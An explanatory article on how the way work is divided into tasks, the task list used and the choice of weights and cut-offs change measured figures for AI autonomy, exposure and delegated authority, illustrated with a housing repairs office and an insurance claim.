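# How the way work is split into tasks changes measured AI autonomy

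## What is being measured when AI autonomy is measured

AI autonomy is the degree to which an AI system works without human involvement. It has become more important in practice with the spread of AI agents, which can use tools to run code, send messages or make bookings as well as answer questions. AI companies, economists and research groups publish related figures, such as the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up, the share of a company's research that AI leads, or the time an agent works before it stops. Every such figure depends on what is counted, so two careful studies of the same workplace can produce very different numbers.

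Some of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomy". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, separates autonomy (how far an agent acts independently of its user) from capability (how well it does on tests). It adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. A test score is little help in working out how much an organisation has handed over to AI. People use "autonomy" for at least four quantities, each of which can change while the others stay the same.

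### Four quantities in one office

Suppose a housing association's repairs office receives 200 letters a week from tenants. An AI assistant reads each letter, finds the tenant's file, estimates the cost of the repair, and drafts a reply. A clerk reads every draft, changes some, and sends the replies. The assistant cannot send anything.

Capability is what the assistant can do. The office could measure it by giving the assistant last year's letters and marking the replies, and the mark would not depend on how much the office then used the assistant. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set METR's measure beside its own usage data and warned against comparing the two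 directly. METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in practice the model pauses to ask questions and users interrupt it. METR also counts hours of human work, while Anthropic's logs show how long the model runs.

Exposure is a judgement that AI could do or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the debate about AI and jobs to a set of scores from 2023. Using only descriptions of American work, human raters and a language model judged whether access to an AI tool would cut the time needed for each activity by at least half without lowering quality. By that test, the repairs office's letters could count as exposed even if the office had never bought an assistant. The scores also depend on the rater. The paper describes a later replication in which three newer models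 applied the same rubric and mean exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6.

Execution is the work the AI system does itself. In the repairs office, it is 200 out of 200 when counted in drafts, or slightly less if the clerk throws a few away and starts again. Delegated authority is what the system may decide without a person's approval. It is 0 out of 200 when counted in letters sent without approval.

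If the manager now lets the assistant send appointment confirmations by itself, and these make up 60 of the 200 letters, delegated authority rises from zero to 30%. Execution does not change, and neither does capability, because the software is the same. Switching to a better model instead would raise capability but leave delegated authority at zero until somebody changed the rule.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. They work at ExxonMobil, and their scheme rates each agent twice, from C1 to C5 for capability and from A1 to A5 for the autonomy the company allows it. The capability rating determines the highest autonomy level allowed. Reviewers then consider the possible harm and whether anyone could undo it, and lower the level if the risk is unacceptable. A system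 that is still too risky at A1 goes back for redesign. The repairs assistant might be rated C3, able to complete tasks that people define, but only A2, where an agent proposes actions and people carry them out.

What an agent is permitted to do can also differ from what it does. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, use "authority" for the decisions an agent may make and "autonomy" for how independently it makes them in practice. An assistant allowed to send confirmations might still ask the clerk about half of them, and only a log would show this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes in its definition of intelligent delegation both the allocation of tasks and a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. By that definition, the repairs office was allocating 200 drafts a week before the manager's change but not delegating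 them.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users think this way. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 uses of agents, from booking travel to emotional support. In the usable written answers, 48.0% asked for the AI to carry out work on its own, 66.2% asked for assistance or collaboration, and 25.6% asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In the ratings, the amount of human collaboration people wanted was not independently related to the amount of automation they wanted. But wanting the AI to lead was associated with wanting more automation, so respondents did not treat control and execution as wholly unrelated. These are stated preferences about scenarios, and people may behave differently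 once an agent has saved them time.

### Tasks, steps, levels and records

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". This definition is broad, and Autor's examples include moving an object and resolving a discrepancy. Counting tasks requires a narrower definition, so here a task is a piece of work named in a list, with a start and an output, such as "estimate the cost of a repair". A step is the smallest piece of work that a given analysis distinguishes, and a task consists of one or more steps. Looking up the price of a boiler valve might be a step in estimating the cost of a repair. The same piece of work can be a task in one analysis and a step in another.

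A task list, or taxonomy, is a fixed catalogue used to count work or AI use. The best known is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

Granularity is how finely an analyst splits work before counting anything. Work has no natural division into tasks, so analysts have to choose one. In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and acknowledged that others could choose differently. Someone making a list to allocate staff or set pay would have reason to split tasks elsewhere.

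An automation level is a rating of how much of a task AI does and how closely a person directs it. Epoch AI rates each task in its list from 0 to 5:

| Level | The AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | Does the whole task |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
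| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5 | Does the task end to end | Has little or no involvement |

Anthropic has adopted the scale for reporting on its own research, with the levels written AL0 to AL5, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale combines two variables: how much of the work the AI does and who decides. The AI's share of the work rises from level 0 to level 4, but a person still approves the output at level 4. The repairs assistant, which is not allowed to send anything, could therefore rate 4 out of 5. IT之家 describes level 4 as work in which people only supervise, which leaves out the approval and so doesn't tell readers who decides.

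Analysts who study actual use start from records, the units in which software logs that use. A record can be a conversation, an API call (one program's request to a model), a turn or an action. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, a turn runs from when the model starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. The software's design determines what counts as a record, so records may not correspond to tasks. One reply to a tenant might be logged as a single conversation, or as a dozen actions if the assistant searches three databases to write it. A random sample of actions therefore overrepresents work that takes many actions, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own sample of tool calls (an agent's individual uses of its tools).

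### The parts of a metric

Every share of work done by AI has a unit (the thing counted), a denominator (all the units in scope), a numerator (the units that meet some condition) and a weight (how much each unit counts). In general form:

share = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Each unit scores 1 if the AI did it, 0 if it did not, or a value in between if the analyst uses levels. When all weights are equal, the formula reduces to a count. Leaving the weights out is still a choice, because it treats posting a letter as equal to estimating the cost of a new roof.

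In the repairs office, the AI's measured share of the work depends on how the analyst divides that work into tasks. One analyst lists a single task, "answer a tenant's letter", and credits the AI if it does most of the task, so the AI scores 100%. Another lists five tasks: find the file, estimate the cost, draft the reply, check it and send it. The AI does three of them, so it scores 60%. Someone who cares about errors might then split the checking into address, cost and wording. The AI still does three tasks, but the list now has seven, so its score falls to 43%.

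Weighting the tasks by time also changes the figure. If the five tasks used to take a clerk 4, 10, 10, 5 and 1 minutes, the assistant does 24 of the 30 minutes' work, or 80%. The figure also depends on which enquiries are counted. If the office also takes 100 telephone calls a week, none of which involve the assistant, then including them means the AI drafts replies to 200 of 300 enquiries, or 67%. All these figures describe the same way of working, in which the assistant sends none of the letters.

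Measures that aim at authority have the same parts and the same weakness. Trumpler and colleagues compute an autonomy score for agents in supply chains from two rates. The initiative rate (IR) is the number of tasks the agent generated for itself divided by all tasks. The consultation rate (CR) is the number of tasks on which the agent consulted someone, again divided by all tasks. The score combines them:

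autonomy score = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and users set them according to how much they care about initiative or outside control. The score depends on what counts as one task. Suppose an agent receives ten tasks, creates ten more and consults its user on five of the twenty. IR is 0.5 and CR is 0.25, so with equal weights the score is about 0.63. If the agent instead records each of its own ten tasks as three smaller ones, with the same five consultations, there are forty tasks, thirty of them its own. IR becomes 0.75, CR becomes 0.125, and the score rises to about 0.81.

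In the simulation that Trumpler and colleagues used to test the score, the agents had a tool for creating tasks and subtasks, so they helped determine the denominator of their own score. The simulated user approved every request. This kept the user's responses from varying, but it also meant that a consultation could lower the autonomy score without any chance of changing what the agent did.

### Why an overseer looks at authority

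*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an actor's oversight of a process as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the desired outputs. The paper calls the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". The definition concerns AI research and development, but it fits the repairs office unchanged.

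As long as the clerk approves each letter, a person can stop it before it reaches a tenant. If the assistant sends letters by itself, people have to exercise control earlier, through the rules the manager writes, or later, through checks on letters already sent. Zheng and colleagues describe this shift across the upper half of their scale. At A3, an agent's actions need approval, or must be reversible or come with safeguards. At A4, people set goals and limits in advance and approve no individual action, even though some actions may be irreversible. At A5, they set only policies. The typical failure also changes, from an unwanted action that a supervisor can catch to a flaw in the design or policy behind many actions. A measure of how much of the work the agent executes could be the same at all three levels.

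Execution still matters to an overseer because it can erode both halves of the definition. Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers could produce more work for review in a given time, and that people who stop doing the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A clerk with ten minutes for 200 drafts has three seconds for each. On paper, no authority has been delegated. The clerk still has formal authority, the right to decide, but by then has very little real authority, or effective control over what goes out.

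Anthropic also holds that good oversight does not require an overseer to approve every action, only to be able to intervene when it matters. That seems right for appointment confirmations but much less so for a letter that refuses a repair, so an overseer needs to know which letters the assistant may send as well as how many. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly treats how much research AI performs and the oversight of AI agents as separate things to measure.

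Authority is the harder of the two to observe. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list the actions their AI systems may take and the approval each one needs, but they warn that practice may differ from the list if exceptions are easy to get or approval is perfunctory. Usage logs, by contrast, can make human control look weaker than it is. An agent that seems to act alone in the record of API calls may have its work reviewed later by a person Anthropic cannot see. The company that supplies the repairs assistant would see 200 finished letters a week in its logs, but nothing the clerk does.

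## Choosing a task list

Counting tasks requires a list of them, and few analysts write their own. In _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 studies of how AI affects work and found that 16 used O*NET in some way. They wrote the review for the programme that runs O*NET, and Lewis works there, which is a reason to discount their praise for the database somewhat.

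### How O*NET is built

O*NET describes more than 900 occupations, each with its own task statements, which are short descriptions of what people in that occupation do. It has about 20,000 task statements in all, or roughly 20 per occupation. O*NET groups these under three levels of work activities: 2,087 detailed, 332 intermediate and 41 general. The same activity can appear in many occupations, so an analyst can use activities to compare a nurse's paperwork with a surveyor's.

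Workers in each occupation and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. The programme's analysts then link tasks to detailed activities. Each task is also either core or supplemental to its occupation. AI metrics often use such ratings as weights. The 2023 exposure scores, for example, give a core task twice the weight of a supplemental one. If an occupation has six core tasks and four supplemental ones, and AI could speed up only the supplemental ones, its exposure is 40% without weights and 25% with them (4 ÷ 16). The ratings cover how often people do a task but not how long it takes, so one study took its estimates of hours from elsewhere to weight tasks by working time.

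O*NET updates its database in batches. According to its _What's New?_ page (2026), the August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations with data from workers or experts, and "emerging tasks" for 49 occupations. More than three quarters of the 912 therefore kept their older ratings. Singulariki's _Where work is changing_, an unofficial display of the previous release, lists 275 new tasks and 53 revised ones, together less than 2% of all tasks in the database.

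Analysts still have good reasons to use O*NET. It covers the whole economy, anyone can download it, and its descriptions draw on people who do the work. Later studies also needed it to compare their results with those of the early studies that had used it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in _Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work_, give this comparability as a reason for keeping to O*NET, even though their theory concerns the order of work, which the database does not record.

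However, studies that use the database do not all count the same things. According to the tables in the review by Putka and colleagues, seven of the 16 studies worked from task statements, three rated work activities, and most of the rest used abilities, skills or scores from earlier studies. A percentage "based on O*NET" may therefore be a share of 20,000 task statements or of 41 work activities.

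### What task statements leave out

Lund and colleagues point out that the researchers who made the 2023 scores said it was unclear whether tasks could capture a whole occupation, and that the analysis would be largely invalid if they could not. A task list leaves out knowledge that workers cannot put into words, as well as things like the trust between a clerk and a difficult tenant.

Putka and colleagues make a similar complaint, drawing on the psychology of work. Psychologists distinguish task performance from "contextual performance", which includes helping colleagues and mentoring junior staff, and the database doesn't list such behaviour. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance far less than it affects tasks. If so, existing studies have overstated how much of a job AI can do, but nobody has yet measured this across occupations. In the repairs office, for example,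 the assistant did 24 of the 30 minutes' work on each letter, or 80%. If the clerk also spends ten unlisted minutes per letter chasing contractors and calming tenants, the assistant's true share is 24 minutes out of 40, or 60%.

A single task statement can also combine different kinds of work. _Measuring AI's Economic Reach_ (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) gives the example "diagnose and repair heating systems". The diagnosis takes judgement but could be done entirely on a computer, while the repair follows a known procedure and must be done by hand. A rater who must give the whole statement one score has to ignore one part or average the two.

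Task lists also leave out the order of tasks, which matters to an overseer because a check can stop a payment only if it happens first. Demirer and colleagues asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, then tested the method on logs of 215,715 cases where the order was known, from organisations including a police force, a hospital and a lender. For 95% of pairs of activities, one came before the other in at least 80% of the cases that contained both, so real work does tend to follow a sequence. The model ordered 79% of all pairs correctly, but only 68% of neighbouring pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

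_AI and jobs_ (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) uses four features to separate complex tasks from simple ones: this kind of interdependence, the knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is and how much context it needs. More than 70% of the experiments it reviews tested simple, well-defined tasks, so there is less evidence about what AI adds to complex tasks, which are also the ones that task lists describe worst.

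The most serious gap for measuring delegated authority is that a task statement names an activity but usually omits who decides the outcome. A task described with a verb such as "analyze" or "review" can include a decision that commits the organisation. The table below compares the heating example with entries from the Process Classification Framework, a catalogue of business processes compiled by working groups at the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC).

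| Statement | List | Where the decision is |
|---|---|---|
| "Diagnose and repair heating systems" | O*NET | Hidden: someone chooses between repair and replacement |
| "Analyze deal options" | APQC | Hidden: whether to buy, merge, split or sell |
| "Process/review requisitions" | APQC | Partly hidden: a reviewer may be able to send a request back |
| "Approve requisitions" | APQC | Stated, but without saying who approves |
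| "Solicit supplier quotes" | APQC | Hidden: which suppliers get the chance to bid |
| "Initiate recall" | APQC | Hidden: the entry names the action but not the choice to recall |

The last column is an interpretation of the wording, and a particular firm may make these choices elsewhere.

O*NET adds new kinds of work late or not at all. Lund and colleagues note that it has no separate category for the data workers AI systems depend on, whom companies often hire in poorer countries. O*NET does look for new tasks within existing occupations. Its _Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0_ records that a method combining AI with subject experts found drone-related tasks for 55 occupations.

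### What speaks for other lists

Work activities are the nearest alternative. There are few enough for people to rate carefully, and they suit comparisons across occupations. In one study in the O*NET programme's review, human raters sorted all 41 general activities and put 16 in the high-exposure group. At that level, though, a single label covers a lot of different work.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga pair each of 18,796 tasks with the detailed activities linked to it, which gives 23,850 units. Diagnosing a heating system and repairing it can therefore get different scores. Each unit gets separate ratings for the reasoning it demands, the physical work it involves and whether laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. They estimate that 40.2% of US working time, weighted by its place in the economy, goes on tasks that AI could help with and that face none of these barriers. Professional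 standards, regulation or the need for a human moral agent block a further 19.6%. The rating for rules comes closer to measuring authority than most exposure scores do, but it covers only what outside institutions permit. The repairs office's manager can forbid the assistant to send letters even if no law requires it.

Lists of abilities and skills are easier to maintain than lists of tasks, because abilities and skills probably change more slowly. A widely used score links ten AI applications, such as speech recognition, to 52 human abilities and then weights each ability by its importance in an occupation. These lists are of little use for measuring execution, because a log can show that an AI system drafted a letter but not that it took over "reasoning". The scores may also be less informative than they seem. Rai (2026) found that this ability-based score and the 2023 task-based one both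 largely reflect how cognitive an occupation's work is, while a score built from the wording of patents was almost uncorrelated with either. The source of a list can also be unclear. Putka and colleagues could not tell where one index got its 32,000 skills, because neither source it cited has a skills list that detailed.

Job advertisements are more current and show how the same occupation differs between employers. But they are also marketing, as the same review points out, and employers follow no common standard for how fully they describe a job.

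Business-process lists help an overseer because they put steps in order and sometimes list approval as a separate step. APQC's sequence for ordering materials runs from reviewing requisitions to approving them, then through quotes and purchase orders to resolving exceptions. An overseer can therefore ask whether a person or an AI system approves the requisitions. APQC's general list has 2,017 entries, weighted towards finance, procurement, personnel, IT and supply chains, so it leaves out much of the work of a hospital or school. Some of its ordering is also a committee's convention. For example, the four entries under "Analyze deal options" are alternatives that a firm might consider in any order.

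An organisation's own event logs can identify who performed a task as well as what was done. For example, one label in the logs that Demirer and colleagues used was "Declaration APPROVED by ADMINISTRATION". Labels still need checking against the process they come from. In the lender's log, the language model treated "A_Accepted" as a final decision to grant a loan, but the label only meant that an application had entered processing.

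Task lists written for one field, such as Epoch AI's for AI research, can divide the work in the ways that matter in that field and specify which approvals count. But their results provide little information about any other kind of work.

### Carrying labels from one list to another

An organisation that prefers a business-process list will find few AI scores for it, because most existing scores are for O*NET's tasks, activities or abilities. Demirer and colleagues tried to transfer task scores to such a list. They started with two labels for each task. One recorded whether human raters in the 2023 study had judged the task exposed. The other, from the Anthropic Economic Index, recorded whether people used Claude for it. They called this second label "execution", although it included cases where the AI only helped.

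Pooling APQC's general framework with 17 industry versions gave 13,482 steps. Software compared the meaning of each step with that of every labelled task and picked the closest task. If the similarity score was at least 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, the step took on that task's labels. Otherwise, it stayed in the sequence but counted as neither exposed nor executed.

| | O*NET tasks | All process steps | Matched steps only |
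|---|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed | 44% | 12% | about 78% |
| AI-executed | 13% | 4% | about 26% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Only 2,067 of the 13,482 steps, or 15%, reached the threshold for a match. About 1,620 steps, or 12% of the total, were exposed, and all of them must be among those that matched. Failed matches therefore account for the entire fall in exposure from 44% to 12%. Among the matched steps, both exposure and execution were higher than on the original list.

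The 78% figure may not hold for business processes in general, because the failures were concentrated in operational and industry-specific work, so the matched steps are not a fair sample. Even if all the transferred labels are correct, exposure on this list could be anywhere from 12%, if no unmatched step is exposed, to 97%, if every one is. The exposed share also depends on the threshold, and it fell below 10% at every higher threshold tested.

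Demirer and colleagues describe the transfer as lossy and do not offer 12% as an estimate of how exposed business processes are. They had to keep unmatched steps in place to find out whether AI-executed steps occur next to each other. Others could mistakenly quote the 12% as a finding about business.

Transferred labels also cannot capture differences between workplaces. Steps at two firms that match the same task receive the same label, even if one firm lets software approve requisitions and the other requires a director's signature.

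### The scores and the list behind them

Lund and colleagues argue that the problems caused by the age of the 2023 scores and the American origin of the list make each other worse. A Danish study could examine only occupations with a clean equivalent in the international classification, and a British study had to assume equivalences. They advise governments to check another country's list against local work before relying on it.

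_How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?_, a replication with newer models by Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), is cited as evidence that dividing jobs into tasks is itself a problem. According to Northwestern University's _Should AI Be Measuring AI?_, the replication's results ranged from 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51% that way. Changing the rater also changed an estimated county-level effect from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant.

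Yin and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed only the rater, so the gap between 14% and 51% is evidence about raters. Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisory roles and jobs that mix mental and physical work, while scores for purely physical and purely linguistic work were stable. They infer that a list of tasks works worst where judgement and relationships matter most. The pattern fits that explanation, but the models might instead differ in their estimates of how much a tool can help a manager. Having one model rate the same supervisory work on two different lists would help distinguish these explanations.

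Putka and colleagues would keep the task list and build better measures on it. They propose 16 indices, some for single tasks or skills and some for whole occupations, because tasks depend on one another and a job may be more than the sum of its tasks. Four cover contextual performance, and most come in pairs, one for automation and one for augmentation. The review defines automation as AI acting without human approval, and augmentation as AI assistance that leaves people fully responsible for decisions. These definitions are based on human approval, as a measure of delegated authority should be. But the indices assess whether current AI could work in these ways, so they would still measure exposure.

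Language models would produce the ratings, averaged over several runs of several models. The review proposes this because, it argues, few human experts understand both a given job and current AI, and hundreds of occupations need frequent updates. Yin and colleagues object that using AI to measure its own reach is circular, Northwestern University reports. Averaging does not answer the objection. The mean of 14% and 51% is 32.5%, which neither rater gave. The review suggests using the spread between models as a measure of uncertainty, which should appear beside every published score. Contextual performance is a harder problem, because the models would first have to write the list of behaviours that they then rate.

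### Checks before adopting a list

The most useful way to check a task list is to record the work before consulting the list. Staff in the repairs office could write down 100 pieces of work as they happen, in their own words, and then try to match each one to a task on the list. Suppose 70 fit and the assistant did 35 of those. The assistant's share is 50% of the work that fits, 35% of all the work if the other 30 pieces count as human work, and 65% if they count as the assistant's. The office should report the 30 separately and look at what they are. If most are calls to contractors or disputes with tenants, the list is wrong for this office, even if many studies have used it.

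Two people should independently assign the same 100 pieces of work to tasks on the list. If they disagree about 20 of them, a five-point change in measured autonomy from one year to the next may be due only to a different person doing the sorting.

The office can test whether a task list captures who has authority by changing a permission on paper and recalculating the scores. If the manager lets the assistant send appointment confirmations by itself, the score for "answer a tenant's letter" stays the same. The list therefore needs a separate entry for approving or sending letters, or at least a note beside each entry of who may make the final decision.

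If any scores come from another list, the office should publish how many entries matched, the matching threshold and the result for the matched entries alone. It should also record which release of each list it used. Demirer and colleagues used a 2023 release of O*NET with roughly 18,000 tasks, while Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used a 2026 release with 18,796.

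## Choosing how finely to split the work

Even with a published task list, an analyst can still choose how finely to split the work by merging entries or breaking them into steps. In the repairs office, the AI's share fell from 60% to 43% when someone split the checking task into three. A longer example shows how much such choices can change a figure, and which figures they don't affect.

### One insurance claim, split several ways

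Suppose an insurer handles a storm damage claim in ten steps, which together took a person 100 minutes before the company adopted an AI system. The system now does eight of the steps, and a claims handler still decides whether to pay and releases the money.

| Step | Minutes | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the claim | 5 | AI |
| 2. Collect documents | 10 | AI |
| 3. Check the cover | 10 | AI |
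| 4. Read the damage report | 15 | AI |
| 5. Find similar claims | 10 | AI |
| 6. Estimate the cost | 15 | AI |
| 7. Flag possible fraud | 5 | AI |
| 8. Decide to pay or refuse | 10 | Person |
| 9. Write to the customer | 15 | AI |
| 10. Release the payment | 5 | Person |

The AI does 80% of the steps and 85% of the minutes. Its share of the minutes is higher because the handler's steps are shorter on average.

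Suppose a manager groups the steps into three tasks to shorten the report: opening the claim (steps 1 and 2), assessing it (3 to 8) and settling it (9 and 10). The AI does all 15 minutes of the opening, 55 of the 65 minutes of assessment and 15 of the 20 minutes of settlement. Under a strict rule, where a task counts as the AI's only if the AI does every step, the AI does one task in three, or 33%. Under a lenient rule, where a task counts if the AI does most of the minutes, it does all three, or 100%. With a single task, "handle a claim", the strict rule gives 0% and the lenient rule gives 100%.

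The AI's share in a count of steps also changes when people split one side's work more finely than the other's. If someone describes each of the AI's steps as two, so that logging the claim becomes opening a file and entering the details, the AI's share rises from 80% to 89% (16 of 18 steps). Splitting each AI step into ten raises it to 98% (80 of 82). Halving only the handler's two steps instead lowers it to 67% (8 of 12), and halving every step leaves it at 80% (16 of 20). The AI system's developers can easily split the work unevenly by accident if they write the list, since they know the AI's work in more detail than the handler's.

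| How the work is split | Every step must be the AI's | Most minutes must be the AI's | Average weighted by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 steps (each AI step halved) | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| 10 steps | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 3 tasks | 33% | 100% | 85% |
| 1 task | 0% | 100% | 85% |

### Why the average stays at 85%

The last column is an instance of a general result about the weighted share used for the repairs office, sum of (w × a) ÷ sum of w, where w is a step's weight and a is its score. To merge some steps into a task, add up their weights to get the task's weight W, and take the weighted mean of their scores as the task's score A:

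W = sum of w over the task's steps

A = sum of (w × a) over the task's steps ÷ W

Multiplying W by A gives the sum of w × a over the task's steps. Each task therefore contributes as much as its steps did separately, so the total doesn't depend on how the steps are grouped into tasks. In the claim, the three tasks contribute 15 × 1 = 15, 65 × (55 ÷ 65) = 55 and 20 × 0.75 = 15 minutes, for a total of 85 minutes out of 100.

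The result holds only if both conditions are met. If the manager keeps the three task scores but counts each task equally, the share becomes the plain average of 100%, 84.6% and 75%, which is 86.5%. The difference is small here only because the three scores are close together. If the manager keeps the weights but replaces each score with a yes or no, the figure depends on the cutoff. Two of the three tasks pass with a cutoff at 80% of the minutes, and one passes with a cutoff at 90%.

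With a cut-off, grouping work into bigger tasks can raise or lower the reported AI share. If all the work becomes one task, the reported share must be either 0% or 100%. When tasks are weighted by their minutes, the true AI share S and the cut-off c limit what the reported share can be. AI does at least a fraction c of the work in tasks that pass and less than c in tasks that fail, so the reported share must lie between (S − c) ÷ (1 − c) and S ÷ c, or between 0 and 1 if those limits fall outside that range. For the claim, where S is 0.85, a cut-off of 0.5 means the reported share is at least 70% however the tasks are grouped. With a cut-off of 0.9, it could be anything from 0% to 94%.

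A "weakest step" rule gives a task the lowest score of any step in it. Merging two tasks therefore gives both the lower of their two scores, so the total cannot rise if the merged task's weight is the sum of the original weights. Weighted by minutes, the claim's total falls from 85% with ten steps to 15% with three tasks and 0% with one. The total can rise if the analyst just counts units. A task list need not follow the order of work, so someone could combine the decision and the release as "authorise payment". The AI would then have eight units out of nine, or 89%, up from eight out of ten, or 80%.

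These rules measure different things, and a figure is misleading mainly when readers don't know which one it measures. The average in minutes measures how much of the former labour the AI now does. The weakest-step rule, applied to the whole claim, measures whether a claim can go through with nobody present, and 0% is correct for that. But the rule would also give 0% if the AI did nothing except log the claim.

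### Time, cost and stakes

The regrouping result assumes a set of weights but doesn't show how to choose them. Minutes are a suitable weight for a question about labour. If the question is about money, and the handler's time costs three times as much as that of the clerks who used to do the rest of the work, the AI's share is 85 ÷ (85 + 45), or 65%.

Weighting the steps by their stakes could lower the AI's share further. The insurer might give one point each to logging, collecting documents, finding similar claims and writing to the customer, three points each to the four steps that feed the decision, ten to the decision and four to the release. The AI would then have 16 of the 30 points, or 53%. Someone has to make up those points, and another manager could reasonably give the decision 20.

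Some common weights also don't add up the way the result requires. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) weights each task by its O*NET importance rating multiplied by its relevance rating. If O*NET's analysts split a task rated 4 out of 5 for importance, both halves would probably get ratings near 4, and together they would count for about twice as much as the original, whereas splitting a 20-minute task in half leaves the total time at 20 minutes. The rule that gives core tasks double weight has the same problem.

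Harm is even harder to add, because a wrong estimate matters mostly if the handler relies on it. In *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*, Li and Ye (2026) account for stakes with both a weight and a floor. They developed a rubric for IT work at a Chinese securities firm that scores each task from 1 to 5 on five features, such as cognitive complexity. The weighted average places the task in one of four levels, from L1, where an agent works alone with spot checks on 5% of its output, to L4, where people do everything. Twelve experts, consulted over three rounds, gave sensitivity to compliance rules 1.5 times the weight of the other features.

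With equal weights, a task that scores 5 for compliance and 1 for everything else averages 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, which is L1. With the extra weight on compliance, it averages 11.5 ÷ 5.5 = 2.1, which is L2, where a person approves the agent's draft. Li and Ye thought that was still too permissive, so they put any task scoring 4 or more for compliance at L3 or higher, where a person leads the work. Across the firm's 127 tasks, the extra weight moved four from L1 to L2, and the L3 minimum moved three from L2 to L3. Few tasks moved, but an average alone would have missed them, and splitting the work more finely would not have stopped low scores elsewhere from offsetting a high compliance score.

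### Whole occupations or individual jobs

Most published evidence on granularity comes from studies of exposure, or of the older idea of a job's "risk of automation". These studies don't measure execution or delegated authority.

The best-known pair of estimates concerns the share of US jobs at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put it at 47% in 2013, and *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put it at 9%. Many later writers, including Li and Ye, cite the pair to show how much a result depends on the unit of analysis. Both figures are now out of date as estimates of what technology can do, but the dispute still matters for measurement because the two studies differed in more than their units.

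Frey and Osborne had machine-learning researchers at a workshop use O*NET's descriptions to judge whether whole occupations could be automated. They kept the 70 occupations on which the researchers were most confident. They then fitted a statistical model relating those judgments to nine features of an occupation, such as originality and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the other 632 could be automated. Everyone in an occupation received the same probability, and jobs above 70% counted as high risk.

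Arntz and colleagues objected that people in the same occupation do different things. Frey and Osborne estimated a 98% chance of automation for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, but only 24% of these clerks worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the estimate was 92%, and only 4% worked with neither. Arntz and colleagues therefore used an international survey in which workers described their jobs. They modelled how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the workers' answers, predicted a new probability for each worker, and kept 70% as the threshold for high risk.

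Arntz and colleagues had no new judgements about which tasks a machine could do and relied on the occupation scores they were criticising, although people often describe their method as scoring tasks instead of occupations. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several possible scores, and an algorithm had to weigh them. The model's inputs included sex, education, income and firm size as well as tasks.

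Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, criticised the use of personal characteristics in particular. They wrote that this approach makes a female taxi driver with a doctorate less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers' jobs vary enough to explain such a large gap, and expected firms to simplify work to suit a new machine, as farms did for the tractor. A later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the same survey without the demographic inputs. It found 14% of jobs at high risk across its members, and 10% in the United States, according to the New Statesman (2020). Osborne and Frey replied that their non-linear model predicted withheld expert verdicts better than the OECD's linear model did.

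Judging by the survey answers, the objection about drivers is plausible for them but less so for bookkeepers. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage later tried to isolate the effect of granularity. They report that, other things being equal, allowing for different tasks within occupations cuts the US figure from 38% to 9%. The nine points between 47% and 38% would then come from other differences between the studies. This comparison comes from one side of the dispute, but it attributes less to granularity than the usual contrast of 47% with 9%.

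The cut-off probably accounts for many of those 29 points. Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, while Arntz and colleagues found that predictions for individual workers were less extreme at both ends. If five of ten workers score 95% and the other five score 5%, half are above the 70% cut-off. If a new model moves those scores to 65% and 35%, nobody is above it, though the average is still 50%.

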